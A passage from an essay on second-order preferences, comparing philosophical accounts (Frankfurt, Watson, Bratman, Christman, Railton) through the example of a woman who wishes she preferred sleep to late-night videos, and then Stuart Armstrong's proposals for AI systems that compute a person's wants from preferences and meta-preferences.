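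Under another rule, lexical priority, a higher-order preference overrides any lower-order one, regardless of how strong each is. The philosopher A. C. W. Bethel gives a good reason to doubt this rule in "Wanting to Want" (1980). A man who wants a Porsche may also want to be rid of that desire, and may then conclude that he ought to drop the second-order desire because it is spoiling his fun. If he is right, it is because of the fun, not because he reached the conclusion at a higher level.

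Stanovich does not treat any level of preference as decisive. He borrows Otto Neurath's image of sailors who repair a boat at sea, standing on some planks while they replace others, and he warns that the planks they stand on may also be rotten. On this view, John's third-order judgement is still useful because it gives some indication of how much he cares about his wish and whether he is likely to work for it, which counting levels would not show.

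### Wanting a preference for the sake of something else

Suppose an eccentric millionaire offers Ben £10,000 if, at noon tomorrow, he prefers a bowl of mud to a bowl of soup. Ben doesn't have to eat either of them, and the millionaire has a reliable brain scanner. Ben would very much like to have this preference. With M for mud and S now for soup, we can write his preferences in Jeffrey's notation:

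S pref M

(M pref S) pref (S pref M)

The smoker's preferences have the same form as Ben's. A machine that took every second-order preference as the person's real view of what to have for lunch would serve Ben mud, even though he wants to want mud only to get the money.

Jeffrey's formula for desirability shows how this happens. The desirability of "Ben prefers mud" is an average over all the ways it could be true, and in nearly all of them he is £10,000 richer. Anything that accompanies a preference can raise the preference's place in the ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* describes Georg Henrik von Wright's distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic preferences. Intrinsic preferences come purely from the agent's own tastes, while reasons outside those tastes can explain or justify extrinsic preferences. If we apply this distinction at the second order,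 Ben's preference for preferring mud is extrinsic.

Less silly cases are harder to spot. Carla has a small income and expensive tastes, and she wishes she wanted only cheap things. If she leaves the good wine on the shelf because she needs to pay the rent, her budget has already affected her choice. A machine that gave the cheap wine extra points because she wishes she preferred it would be counting her budget twice. If she came into some money, she might lose the wish overnight, and would be annoyed if the machine kept buying the cheap wine.

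We can often identify an instrumental reason by imagining that it no longer applies, as with the pill that would leave Ana rested however late she stayed up. If the millionaire paid Ben regardless, Ben would no longer wish to prefer mud. But real wishes may be only partly instrumental. Ana may want to prefer sleep partly because the preference would help her sleep, and partly because she doesn't like being someone a phone can keep awake.

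Donald Bruckner concludes in "Second-Order Preferences and Instrumental Rationality" (2011) that second-order preferences have no role in recommending or evaluating actions aimed at ordinary ends, and matter only for actions that help to change or maintain first-order preferences. On this view, Ana's wish to prefer sleep gives her no reason to switch off the video at midnight, but it may give her a reason to delete the app or take up running.

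Bruckner reaches this conclusion by rejecting two stronger views. The first is lexical priority, on which second-order preferences always win. His example is Kara, who would prefer to prefer spending now to saving now. Lexical priority implies that she should spend now, however much she wants to save. The second view is that a second-order preference only adds some force to the first-order preference it favours. But Bruckner distinguishes a mere second-order preference from a fully reflective judgement about a first-order preference, so someone who thinks Ana's considered judgement should count for more at midnight isn't necessarily disagreeing with him.

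He proposes putting second-order preferences into the person's ordinary ordering, as preferences about one more feature of her life. The table of Ana's four midnights is one such ordering. Once midnight comes and she prefers the video, only the first two rows are open to her. Watching is worth 6 and sleeping 4, so by her ordering she should watch. Earlier in the day, she might be able to make the third row, which is worth 8, more likely. Her second-order preference therefore gives her a reason to take up running at noon but no reason to go to bed at midnight, as Bruckner's view implies.

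This seems right about Ben and Kara. The distinction is harder to draw for Ana, because people often acquire a taste by acting as if they had it. Whether a week of going to bed reluctantly would teach her to like it is a factual question. If it would, then switching off the video tonight is also a way of changing her preferences, and Bruckner can allow her wish to count in favour of switching it off.

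### Whether to act on the preferred ranking

Suppose an AI knows that Ana ranks the ordering "sleep > book > video" above all others, but that her current ordering is the reverse. It could act on the preferred ordering tonight and stop the video. It could instead let the video play and help her acquire the preferred ordering over the coming months, or it could do neither. Her ranking of rankings is compatible with all three options.

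Each has some support in the examples. Sen's prisoners do better when they immediately act on an ordering they don't have. Bruckner's view supports helping Ana to change. Frankfurt's physician wanted to desire the drug without taking it, so he would strongly object if anyone acted on the desire he hoped to have. Ben might likewise be happy for someone to hypnotise him into liking mud, but only if nobody then gave him mud to eat.

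An AI that stops Ana's video at once may be acting on a preference she has only wished for, which the word "preferred" tends to hide. *Temptation and preference-based instrumental rationality* (Thoma, 2018) discusses people whose preferences shift temporarily, such as someone who plans to stream one episode in a coffee break and then wants to watch another. She seems to do better by her own standards if she resists, but resisting means acting against the preferences she has at the time, and it is puzzling how a theory of rationality based on preferences could require this. The streamer did prefer to stop after one episode when she made her plan, but Ana may never have preferred sleep to the video on any night.

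Ji's model of choice shows how people with the same ranking of rankings can need different treatment. He gives the value of choosing an option x from a menu A as v(x) − v(r(A)), where r(A) is a reference option against which the person measures her choice. Suppose the menu contains only sleep and the video, with the ideal values from before, 3 and 1. Someone who measures her choices against the worst option takes pride in resisting the video, so choosing sleep is worth 3 − 1 = 2 to her. If her phone locks at eleven, sleep is the only option left and becomes its own reference point, so choosing it is worth 3 − 3 = 0. Someone who measures her choices against the best option gets 0 for choosing sleep and feels guilty if she chooses the video, which is worth 1 − 3 = −2. The lock protects her from this guilt, and choosing sleep is still worth 0 to her.

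The ranking of rankings in Ji's model depends only on v, so it is the same for both people. The lock deprives one of something and spares the other a bad night. An AI would have to learn how Ana feels about being stopped to find out which of them she is.

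## The view that authority comes from something other than order

A ranking of rankings shows which preferences Ana would like to have, but not why those should count for more than the ones she has. Several philosophers agree with Frankfurt that only some of a person's desires have the authority to represent what she wants, but deny that a desire gets this authority from being about another desire. They variously attribute it to her judgement of what is worth doing, her plans, her personality as a whole, how she came to have the desire, or what she would want if fully informed.

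### Judging what is worth doing

In the 1975 paper that criticised Frankfurt, Watson also offered an alternative based on the difference between wanting something and valuing it. A mother may feel a sudden urge to drown her screaming baby in the bath, and a squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his racket into his opponent's face. Neither sees any good in the act, not even a small good that other considerations outweigh. More often, people see some value in what they want, but want it more than they value it. Ana thinks the videos are fun and that fun is worth something, but her desire for the next one is out of proportion to what she thinks it is worth.

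Watson takes this view from Plato, who held that reason has its own desires for whatever it judges to be good. If Plato is right, "what Ana most wants" can mean what she values most as well as her strongest desire. She can then truthfully say at midnight that she isn't doing what she most wants to do, even though her strongest desire is for the video. But on Hume's view, reason only serves the ends a person already has, so the phrase can only mean her strongest desire.

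According to Watson, a person's values are the principles and ends that she would say, "in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment", define a good, fulfilling and defensible life. These values, together with her factual beliefs, lead her to judgements about what to do, all things considered. She acts freely to the extent that the same considerations also move her to act.

Watson argues that values have this authority because nobody can stand back from all of her values at once. Ana can disown her craving, and she can disown one of her values in light of others, but if she disowned all of them she would have no point of view from which to disown anything. She could be indifferent to her second-order desires and still have a point of view. Watson can also explain why second-order volitions seem so authoritative. Ana's reasons for going to sleep are also reasons for wanting to act on her desire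 for sleep, so once she judges that sleep is better, she will usually form the second-order volition as well.

Watson allows that people can value having appetites and satisfying them. People value dinner partly because they get hungry, and most would think they had lost something if a tasteless capsule replaced it. Ana might similarly value having a taste for videos and indulging it at seven in the evening, even if she regrets it at midnight.

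Some desires also distort people's judgement while they last. Ana may sincerely think at midnight that one more video is worth it, and regret that judgement at noon. Watson's appeal to a cool moment favours her judgement at noon. *Multiplicity, Self-Narrative, and Akrasia* (2014) describes a harder case, in which someone tends to put career above family while at work and does the reverse at home. Neither judgement is the effect of a passing craving. If Ana values rest when it is day and values having a few hours to herself when it is night, an AI that waits for her to be "cool" may simply be siding with her daytime values. Watson himself was inclined to think that someone divided severely enough between two standpoints has no standpoint at all.

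Piper objects in *The Problem of Rational Final Ends* that calling a life defensible doesn't make it so, since someone could also call a life spent howling at the moon every evening defensible. This objection matters less to an AI that only has to find out what Ana values. But it means that even her poor judgements represent what she values.

The main difficulty is that people can willingly act against what they judge best. Suppose Ana thinks it would be better to sleep, and says so, but cheerfully decides to finish the series because she is enjoying it. By Watson's test, her desire to keep watching lacks authority, though nobody would say it had overpowered her. Stump (1988) notes in *Sanctification, Hardening of the Heart, and Frankfurt's Concept of Free Will* that Watson became dissatisfied with how closely he had tied a person's values to her rational principles.

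The philosopher August Gorman proposes that a weak-willed person would, on reflection, see some value in acting on her desire beyond getting rid of it, while a person acting under compulsion would not. Ana's late night is at worst weak-willed if she would admit that the series is fun, and closer to compulsion if she watches only to quiet a craving. She judges that sleep is better in both cases, but an AI might reasonably leave her alone in the first and help her lose the craving in the second.

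On Watson's test, Ana's desire for sleep has authority if she calmly judges that sleep is worth more than the video. Her second-order preference is only a sign of that judgement, and sometimes a misleading one. If she thought the videos well worth a late night, and wished to lose her taste for them only because her sister makes fun of it, her desire to watch them would have authority instead.

### Adding judgement to the hierarchy

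Stump tries to keep Frankfurt's hierarchy of desires and give the higher-order ones the authority that Watson found missing. Following Thomas Aquinas, she holds that a person forms a second-order volition only if her intellect represents the first-order volition, under some description, as a good to pursue. This reasoning is the person's own even if it is hasty, invalid or unconscious. Stump argues that someone could remain a person after losing the capacity for emotion, but not after losing the capacity to reason. On this account, a person's second-order desires represent her because they express her reasoning about her own will.

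This also limits the number of levels. If Ana asks whether she should want to want sleep, she has to ask again whether sleep is good, and the third level only repeats the reasoning of the second. Stump allows an exception for desires that persist after a person changes their mind. Her example is a lapsed Southern Baptist who joins a sailing club and enjoys a beer after races, but still notices a wish not to want the beer. He has thought about that wish and rejected it, so he forms a third-order desire to be rid of it, which he will no longer need once the wish fades.

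The argument assumes that wanting to have a desire makes sense only if the thing desired is good. This assumption fails for Frankfurt's physician and for Ben, whose only reason for wanting to prefer mud is the money. Stump's account works best for people who want a desire because of what the desire is for, as Ana probably does.

If Ana's reasoning favours sleep, she endorses her desire for sleep even on the nights when she fails to act on it. If she also thinks it is good to be spontaneous, and so wants to act on her desire for the video too, Stump would say that she doesn't act with a free will, whichever desire she follows. An AI could then do little for her freedom until she made up her mind.

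Stump thinks nobody can produce another person's second-order volitions, because a planted thought has to pass through that person's own reasoning before she acts on it. Someone who had thoughts planted in her continuously would be a puppet and no longer a person. This view is too lenient about slow manipulation. If an app spent a year persuading Ana that she was a night owl, it would be working through her reasoning the whole time, so on Stump's account her new approval of her late nights would be fully her own.

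### Having a policy

The philosopher Michael Bratman replaces Ana's wish with something more like a decision. In his view, as Sayre-McCord and Smith explain it, a desire is a person's own when she has an intention or policy of treating it as providing a reason. Suppose Ana has decided that after eleven, enjoying another video doesn't count as a reason to watch it. She may still want the video at midnight, but her policy is to give that desire no weight when she decides what to do. Bratman also requires that the policy not conflict with her other policies about which desires to count.

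Policies are attitudes towards desires, so Bratman keeps Frankfurt's levels. But he thinks policies get their authority from the way they organise a life over time. Ana's policy links what she does on Monday with what she does on Thursday. It lets her agree to an eight o'clock meeting and tell her friends not to ring late, which a mere wish that she felt sleepier would not. A policy can also settle questions that judgements of value leave open. Ana might think a life of late evenings and a life of early mornings equally good, and still settle on one of them.

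Sayre-McCord and Smith ask whether someone could have a policy of treating a desire as a reason while believing that it gives her none. A man might make it his policy to count his desire for revenge in his decisions, because the men in his family always have, while thinking that revenge is never worth anything. If this is possible, treating the desire as a reason hardly seems enough to make it his own. If it isn't possible, having the policy amounts to making a judgement of value, and Bratman's account is no longer distinct from Watson's. Bratman's account best avoids this dilemma when a person's values permit several ways of living and she commits herself to one of them, because her policy then adds to her judgement without contradicting it.

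Bratman's test supports Ana's desire for sleep only if she has adopted a policy, and many people who wish they went to bed earlier have never adopted one. If she has a policy but breaks it four nights out of five, it isn't clear when it stops being her policy and becomes just something she says. Policies also don't always favour restraint. If she decided years ago that Fridays don't count, the test would support her desire to watch videos every Friday, even if part of her still wished she didn't want to.

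### Looking at the whole self

The philosopher Marilyn Friedman denied that any level is privileged. Christman (1991), in *Autonomy and Personal History*, quotes her view from *Autonomy and the split-level self* (1986) that a person achieves autonomy by integrating her motives, her intermediate standards and her highest principles. Ana's principles may lead her to reject a desire, but a desire that won't go away may also show that something is wrong with her principles. For example, if her rule about being in bed by ten makes her miserable, that is a reason to doubt the rule.

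Arpaly and Schroeder (1999), in *Praise, blame and the whole self*, apply a similar idea to moral responsibility. They hold that people deserve praise or blame for an action to the extent that its motives are well integrated into their personality. A motive is well integrated if it is deep and doesn't conflict with other deep beliefs and desires. Their argument draws on "inverse akrasia", in which someone acts against their own best judgement, but the judgement is wrong and the action is right. We often admire people who do the right thing despite their principles, which would be strange if only their principles represented them. *Inverse enkrasia and the real self* groups this view with several others as "anti-reflectivist", because on all of them a motive can show what someone truly cares about even if they don't endorse it.

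Ana's clicks show how often she gives in to her desire for videos, but not how much of the rest of her life that desire is connected to. She might watch people restoring wooden boats, spend her weekends in a boatyard and ring her father to talk about varnish, or she might watch whatever comes up next and remember none of it in the morning. Her wish to sleep earlier could vary in the same way, since it may be bound up with her work and health or she may have picked it up last week from a podcast. By this test, a desire for boat videos that is part of her wider life could have more authority than a wish to sleep earlier that came from a podcast, even though only the wish to sleep earlier is a second-order preference.

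Sayre-McCord and Smith hold that a person's beliefs and desires are her own if they are robust, meaning that they would survive new experience, information and reflection, whether or not she approves of them. But they don't think robustness settles which desires she should act on. In their account, acting autonomously depends on whether she has reason to have the desire and to act on it.

Christman objects to the integration test because somebody could condition a person into having perfectly coherent desires. Extending the test over a whole life doesn't help, because a whole life can be "'coherently' manipulated" too. Ordinary habit can have a similar effect. After ten years of late nights, Ana's friends may be the people who are online at one in the morning, and she may have taken a job with late shifts to suit her hours. Her desire for videos would now fit well with the rest of her life,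 partly because she had acted on it so often.

### Asking how the desire came about

Christman's own test concerns the history of the desire. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, sets out its three conditions. First, the person did not resist the development of the desire when she attended to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it. Second, her lack of resistance is not due to anything that inhibits self-reflection. Third, her reflection is minimally rational and free of self-deception. The standard of rationality is deliberately low and mainly excludes obvious inconsistencies.

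For Christman, a desire can be a person's own even if other people influenced it, since other people influence everyone's desires. If Ana got her taste for crime dramas from her grandmother and doesn't object to that, the taste is hers. The desire doesn't have to be good, and its history doesn't have to be respectable. He argues that for any process that supposedly undermines autonomy, we can imagine someone who autonomously wants her choices to come about that way.

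The test handles some cases that approval alone cannot. Hyun argues in *Individual Autonomy and Authenticity* (1999) that moving up to higher levels of desire cannot guarantee autonomy, because the higher desires may also come from indoctrination. Christman's test examines the history of Ana's wish as well as that of her craving. Suppose the app started each video automatically, learned which pictures kept her watching and sent a notification whenever she put the phone down. If she would have resisted had she watched this happening, her craving fails the test. Her wish to sleep earlier may also fail if she has it because the maker of her sleep tracker has been frightening her with adverts. The test can rule out desires, but if both pass, it doesn't rank them.

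Mele points out that the rationality requirement applies only to reflection on how the desire developed. Ana may have welcomed her taste for videos at fifteen but find it intolerable now, and Christman's original conditions apply only to her at fifteen. Christman told Mele that he would also require a person to be minimally rational in the present. This helps, but a person can be rational about a desire and still detest it.

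In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, Christman later raised the more general problem that accounts resting on self-reflection seem to assume more self-knowledge than most people can achieve. An AI might have better records than Ana of how the app shaped her evenings, but it would still have to estimate what she would have thought of them at the time.

### Asking an informed version of the person

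Peter Railton's test comes from a theory of what is good for someone, not from the debate about which desires are a person's own. In *Moral Realism* (1986), Railton imagines giving a person, A, full and vivid knowledge of herself and her circumstances, unlimited imagination, and faultless reasoning about means to ends. He calls this idealized person A+. The test is to ask what A+ would want A to want if A+ were in A's actual position.

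Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and longs for a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus knows this, and would want to want clear liquids if he were in Lonnie's place. Another traveller, Tad, is in the same state but already wants clear liquids. He drinks them and perks up, while Lonnie remains listless. Railton's explanation is that Tad's wants were closer to his interests.

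The test is second-order because A+'s desires for herself would be a poor guide to what is good for A. A+ knows everything, so she has no desire to learn more, but she might want A to want to learn more. This structure resembles Frankfurt's, except that the second-order desire belongs to the informed person, not the actual one. Even if Lonnie approved of his craving for milk, his approval would carry no special weight.

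Ana isn't in Lonnie's position, because she already knows she will be tired. But Railton's test requires much more knowledge than that. Ana-Plus would know how Ana would feel after a month of early nights, and whether the videos are her only rest from looking after other people. Ana-Plus might want Ana to want sleep, or might equally want Ana to keep her late nights and stop wishing she were different.

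Railton recognises that idealising someone may change the desires we wanted to measure. Even asking people to reflect on their preferences can alter their answers, and he thinks we need a "perturbation theory" to allow for this when we attribute interests to them. The informed person may also find several sets of wants equally attractive. Railton suggests ways to get definite answers, but he acknowledges that they depend on large assumptions, including that the order in which someone learns the facts makes no difference in the end. That may be false for Ana, who could react differently to the pleasures of late nights if she had first felt the full effect of a year without enough sleep.

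More information wouldn't necessarily improve her ends, either. Railton accepts that some people may have interests in things that others find repulsive. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, argues that the account has difficulty achieving all the goals Railton set for it. Some writers on AI would nevertheless have a machine follow "extrapolated volition", a closely related idea.

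### Huckleberry Finn's conscience

In Mark Twain's *The Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* (1884), Huck travels down the Mississippi with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Huck believes, like the adults around him, that helping Jim is stealing from Jim's owner, and he sets off in a canoe to turn him in. But when he meets two men hunting for runaways, he can't do it. He lets them think there is smallpox on the raft, and they leave. Afterwards he feels he has done wrong.

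If Huck's principles represent him, he failed that day, and an AI that served his considered view would have helped him hand Jim over. Watson's test seems to imply this. Watson says that attitudes merely absorbed from upbringing are not values, even when they make someone feel guilty, but he is thinking of people who no longer see any justification for the attitude, such as someone who still recoils from divorce without thinking it wrong. Huck doesn't doubt that slavery is justified.

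Arpaly and Schroeder's view handles Huck's case much better. His friendship with Jim runs through the whole journey and moves him more deeply than the rule about property. Railton's test probably favours his loyalty to Jim as well, if vivid knowledge of Jim's life would change what Huck wants. Bratman's test gives an odder result. Huck concludes that he would have felt just as bad if he had given Jim up, and resolves from then on to do whatever comes handiest at the time. This is a policy of ignoring his conscience, and it gives his loyalty no particular standing.

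A defender of the hierarchy can reply that Huck has a moral belief, which isn't the same as a second-order volition. Later in the book he tries to pray to become a better boy but can't, because he knows he doesn't mean it. He writes a letter revealing where Jim is, then tears it up and decides he will go to hell. On this reading, Huck never wholeheartedly wanted his desire to help Jim to be overridden, and by the end he wants it to guide what he does. The reply seems right about the later scene, and it makes Huck's case a much better objection to Watson than to Frankfurt.

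Clarke (2020), in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, argues that the novel doesn't support the lessons that Arpaly and Jonathan Bennett draw from it, particularly given the last part, where Huck goes along with Tom Sawyer's elaborate games while Jim remains locked up. We would hardly expect this if deep concern for Jim were guiding him. But philosophers can invent a simpler Huck who sincerely wants his conscience to win and helps Jim anyway. A defender of the hierarchy then has to say that kindness overcame this boy against his will. *Unprincipled Virtue*, Metapsychology's review of Arpaly's book of that name, raises a worry of this kind, that it is odd to praise someone who sees his own kindness as immoral and can't help it. Even if praising the simpler Huck is odd, that gives nobody a reason to help him act on the desires he wants to have.

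### A man taught to wish his desires away

Daniel is gay and grew up in a church that taught him his desires were corrupt. As an adult he wishes he didn't have them, and he wants his desire to resist them to determine what he does. This is a clear second-order volition, and on Frankfurt's account it represents what Daniel himself wants.

Watson describes a man much like this, who thinks his sexual inclinations are the work of the devil. He contrasts him with someone who chooses celibacy as the most fulfilling life for himself but recognises that he is giving up something of value. The man who blames the devil sees no loss at all. It would be useful to ask Daniel whether he sees any, but the contrast doesn't decide in favour of Daniel's desires, because Watson takes the man who blames the devil to be thoroughly estranged from his inclinations.

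Much depends on whether Daniel still believes what the church taught him. If he has stopped believing it and the wish survives only as guilt, he is like Stump's lapsed Baptist. Watson would count the wish as a leftover of Daniel's upbringing, and Stump would expect Daniel to form a third-order desire to be rid of it. If he still believes it, both tests favour the wish. Arpaly and Schroeder would look at how deep each motive goes, and both his desire for love and his faith may go very deep.

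Christman's test is more promising. If Daniel learned to hate his desires because adults shamed him whenever he questioned them, the shaming may have kept him from resisting by inhibiting his self-reflection. But he might recall every detail of his childhood and be grateful for it. Christman notes that severe enough conditioning could make someone keep identifying with a desire even after learning where it came from, and he adds conditions meant to exclude such people. Applying those conditions to Daniel requires deciding whether his gratitude is also an effect of the conditioning.

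The defender of the hierarchy has two replies. The first is to add Dworkin's requirement of procedural independence, which rules out approval obtained by manipulation. This may not be enough, since Vice (1999) argues in *Personal Autonomy* that people can meet Dworkin's conditions and still clearly lack autonomy. The second is that Daniel may be a thoughtful adult with a demanding faith, and that anyone who dismisses his wish is deciding for him which of his commitments are real. This is a serious concern, but an AI could respect it without taking his wish as an instruction to change him. It might decline both to help him suppress his desires and to argue him out of his religion.

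### Wants trimmed to fit oppression

The conflict between Daniel's levels is at least a sign that something may be wrong. Some people who live under oppression have no such conflict. Philosophers speak of "adaptive preferences" when people stop wanting what they can't have, like the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Suppose Esther grows up in a place where girls don't go to school. She wants to marry young and keep house, she is glad that she wants it, and she thinks that girls who want more are asking for trouble. Her second-order preferences endorse what she wants, so under Frankfurt's test they have nothing to correct.

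Integration doesn't help much here, because Esther's wants fit together well. Friedman's view does give some weight to feelings that don't fit, such as her envy of her brother's schoolbooks, which she can't explain. An AI that ranked her desires by her second-order preferences would filter out this evidence. *Life as an Adjunct* draws on Friedman and on the philosopher Diana Tietjens Meyers to explain how women can be autonomous even though society has shaped their values. They can reflect critically on conventional norms, and society contains more than one set of these. Esther's difficulty may be that she has encountered only one set.

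Christman's test is whether a person would have resisted the development of her wants if she had attended to it. But the upbringing that shaped her wants also shaped what she would resist, so we learn little from her acceptance unless we know that she had a real chance to question how she was raised.

Esther-Plus would know what school is like, which seems to give Railton's test an advantage, but the test depends on what she would want Esther to want in Esther's actual circumstances. If school is out of reach and girls who long for it suffer for it, Esther-Plus might, out of kindness, want her to want less. That could be sound advice to Esther as things stand, but it would be a terrible guide for a government, or for an AI with any power over whether the school gets built.

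A defender of the hierarchy can fairly reply that oppression narrowed Esther's first-order preferences too, so ignoring her second-order preferences wouldn't reveal what she would otherwise have wanted. Any test that starts from her present psychology will have this problem. She may most need a wider set of options and the chance to try them.

### The tests applied to Ana

The rival tests also involve second-order attitudes. Bratman's policies are about desires, Railton's informed person has wants about wants, and Christman asks about a person's attitude to how her desire arose. *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) classes Christman with Dworkin and Mele as a "procedural" defender of the hierarchy, and Bratman with Frankfurt as a "structural" one. A defender of the hierarchy could therefore accept most of these conditions as improvements. But the authority would then come from the planning, the information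 or the history, and a second-order preference that lacked them would have no more authority than any other desire.

| Test | Evidence an AI would need | Verdict on Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluative judgement (Watson, Stump) | What she thinks is worth doing when she is calm and honest with herself | Sleep, if she judges it better and not merely more respectable |
| Policy (Bratman) | Whether she has decided how much the desire should count, and still keeps to that decision | Sleep if she has such a policy, and no verdict if she only has a wish |
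| Whole self (Friedman; Arpaly and Schroeder) | How each desire connects with the rest of her life | Usually sleep if she watches whatever comes next, but perhaps the boat videos |
| History (Christman) | How each desire developed, and whether she would have resisted | Against the craving if she would have resisted the app's methods, but her wish must pass as well |
| Informed self (Railton) | What she would want herself to want if she knew all the facts | Probably sleep, unless the late nights do more for her than she realises |

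## Proposals to compute what a person wants from their meta-preferences

Somebody has to gather the evidence for all of these tests and apply them. A few AI researchers have proposed having the machine do this by collecting Ana's preferences and meta-preferences and computing from them a single answer about what she wants. The most detailed proposals come from Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician who worked on AI safety at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. He first let higher-order preferences override lower ones completely, and later let them change only how much the lower ones count.

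### Counting as a bias only what the person disowns

Armstrong started from a problem with inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI watches what someone does and infers the goal that would explain it. In a cooperative version, the AI assumes that the person knows her true goal and is trying to achieve it. Armstrong objects in *Learning (meta-)preferences* that people procrastinate when they would rather work, and have prejudices they don't want. Suppose a manager says he wants to treat job applicants fairly but keeps rejecting the foreign ones. The AI could infer his true goal from either his choices or his words, and nothing in its design favours one over the other.

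Armstrong proposes that the AI start from a person's revealed preferences and correct them for bias, using a model of her meta-preferences. She may disown an influence on her decisions, such as a prejudice or a passing worry, or want her decisions to meet a standard they don't yet meet, such as consistency from one day to the next. Something counts as a bias only if she regards it as one, at some level. If Ana's night-owl neighbour is happy with how he spends his nights, the AI corrects nothing, even if he loses as much sleep as she does.

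This is attractive because the person, not a psychologist, sets the standard for what counts as a mistake. But it also means that the AI misses biases people haven't noticed. For example, a manager who doesn't know why he rejects foreign applicants hasn't disowned the bias behind his decisions. Armstrong considers using the meta-preferences that the manager would have endorsed if asked, but acknowledges that an AI could then influence the result by choosing which questions to ask. As a partial safeguard, he suggests inferring preferences from behaviour that the AI can no longer affect, such as what the person did over the past year.

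Armstrong wanted to weigh preferences against meta-preferences. Someone may want to procrastinate less, but not if she would lose too much of her imagination. He couldn't see how the weighting would work, so he assumed lexical priority instead, which lets a third-order preference for imagination override part of a second-order preference against procrastinating. He stops at fourth-order preferences (meta-meta-meta-preferences) because with endless levels the calculation might never reach an answer.

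Stopping at fourth-order preferences leaves nothing to correct them. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, explains why a stopping point like this is hard to avoid. A system learns by adjusting something against a measure of success, so if it adjusts a supposedly final value, it must be using some further standard that it isn't adjusting. Here, the fourth-order preferences are that standard. If Ana picked hers up from a chance remark of her sister's, lexical priority would let that remark influence every level below.

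Armstrong uses a story about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser to show that a third level makes sense. A waitress offers Morgenbesser apple or blueberry pie, and he orders the apple. When she comes back to say that there is also cherry, he replies that in that case he'll have the blueberry. Most people have a meta-preference that an option they don't choose shouldn't affect their choice among the others.

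Suppose a dinner guest takes the second-largest slice of cake so as not to seem greedy. If there are three slices, she takes the middle one. If another guest has already taken the largest, the middle slice becomes the greedy choice, so she takes the smallest. Her preference between those two slices depends on a third that she was never going to take. This breaks her own rule, but nobody would think she was confused. Armstrong attributes her choices to a meta-meta-preference for following her manners over the rule.

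The example is a good warning against applying someone's general principles about decisions everywhere, but we may not need a third level to explain it. We could say that she cares more about manners than about the rule. We could also describe her options more fully. Taking the middle slice while a bigger one remains is different from taking the biggest slice left, so under this description she never broke the rule. An AI that relied on lexical priority would have to find a third-order preference before it could let her be polite, and few people at a dinner have formed one. Armstrong hoped that a good enough AI would think of both the rule and the exception, and correctly predict that people would endorse the exception.

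### From small preferences to one utility function

By 2019, Armstrong no longer let higher-order preferences automatically override other preferences. He published a research agenda for turning one person's preferences, at or around one moment, into a utility function, which assigns a number to each way the world could go so that an AI can compare them. He discussed the agenda in *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), a Future of Life Institute podcast interview. He chose a utility function mainly because it is stable. He argues that agents without one lose things they value through inconsistent choices, and that their preferences may drift in directions nobody can control.

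Armstrong's first step is to assume that a person's preferences are the judgements of better and worse she makes within her mental models, the simplified pictures of the world people use when they think about a choice. He needs this normative assumption because he and Sören Mindermann had shown that behaviour alone is not enough to distinguish what people want from the mistakes they make. Someone imagining a trip to the cinema, for example, may prefer going with a friend to going alone, while leaving nearly everything else about the world out of the picture. Armstrong calls this a partial preference, which compares situations that differ in one respect and holds the rest fixed.

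When Ana is lying in bed with her phone, one of her partial preferences is to see the next video rather than turn off the light. If the app starts a video by itself while she is half asleep, she hasn't compared anything, so on this definition the viewing is poor evidence of what she prefers. A system that learned only from clicks and viewing time would still count it as evidence.

People have very few partial preferences in mind at any moment, and the AI needs many. It therefore also uses the ones a person would form in reply to a "one-step hypothetical", a short question that stays close to their ordinary experience. A longer question can create the preference it is meant to reveal. *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*, Armstrong's 2018 forerunner of the agenda, gives the example of someone who has never thought about liposuction. He may turn against it if he first hears about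 lazy people cheating, and approve of it if he first hears about efficient people optimising. The AI could ask Ana whether she would like to be asleep by midnight, but it couldn't first show her a long film about sleep and dementia. Her answers to very strange questions, such as what she would owe to conscious plants, would count for less, because the ideas she uses to answer them may not apply.

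Each partial preference has a weight, which is how strongly the person holds it compared with her others. The AI groups similar preferences and uses machine learning to extend each group to situations she has never considered. It then adds up the results according to their weights. Armstrong thinks two preferences are rarely exact opposites, so the sum will usually favour some compromise. For Ana, that might be an hour of videos before ten.

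Armstrong treats preferences about what kind of person to be differently. He considers them fragile, and by default he combines them with a "smooth minimum", which gives most weight to whichever preference is least satisfied. Suppose one plan scores 9 for making Ana disciplined and 1 for keeping her spontaneous, and another scores 4 for each. Adding the scores favours the first plan by 10 to 8. Taking the minimum favours the second by 4 to 1, because it leaves neither preference almost entirely unsatisfied.

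The AI then combines the meta-preferences at the highest level, uses the result to raise or lower the weights on the level below, and repeats this at each lower level. A higher-level preference need not override a lower-level one. In one of Armstrong's examples, a vague wish to live up to some formal standard of behaviour doesn't have to overrule a strong love for a particular person.

It isn't obvious where Ana's wish belongs in this procedure. "I want to be someone who'd rather sleep" describes the kind of person she hopes to be, but it is also a preference about a preference. Armstrong notes that people often phrase meta-preferences this way. Ana's evening could easily turn out differently depending on how the AI classifies the wish. If the AI treats it as one of her hopes for herself, it will balance it against her other hopes. If it treats the wish as a meta-preference, it will directly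 reduce the weight it gives to videos.

A person may also have views about how the calculation should work. Philosophers might want higher-order preferences to count for more, or simple ones to get a bonus. Armstrong combines these views by his standard method, then uses the result to change how the AI treats the person's other preferences. The standard method has its own weight, so a weak wish to change it makes only a small difference. Someone who felt strongly enough that her higher-order preferences should always prevail could get something close to lexical priority for them.

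Armstrong leaves the problem of self-referential preferences unsolved. For example, "Penalise all simple meta-preferences" is itself a simple meta-preference, so it penalises itself. He expects logicians can deal with such puzzles. He is more worried that people commonly reject any values someone else has worked out for them.

### How a meta-preference changes a weight

The 2018 post gives more of the arithmetic. Besides giving each value a weight, the AI estimates how far each value endorses or disowns the others. Armstrong's example is a man who likes bacon and also wants to stay slim. If he comes to hold that he isn't worried about his weight, this lowers the weight on slimness, but never below zero, because disowning the wish to be slim is different from wanting to be fat. Likewise, however firmly Ana disowned her craving, the AI would not conclude that videos were bad for her and start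 hiding them.

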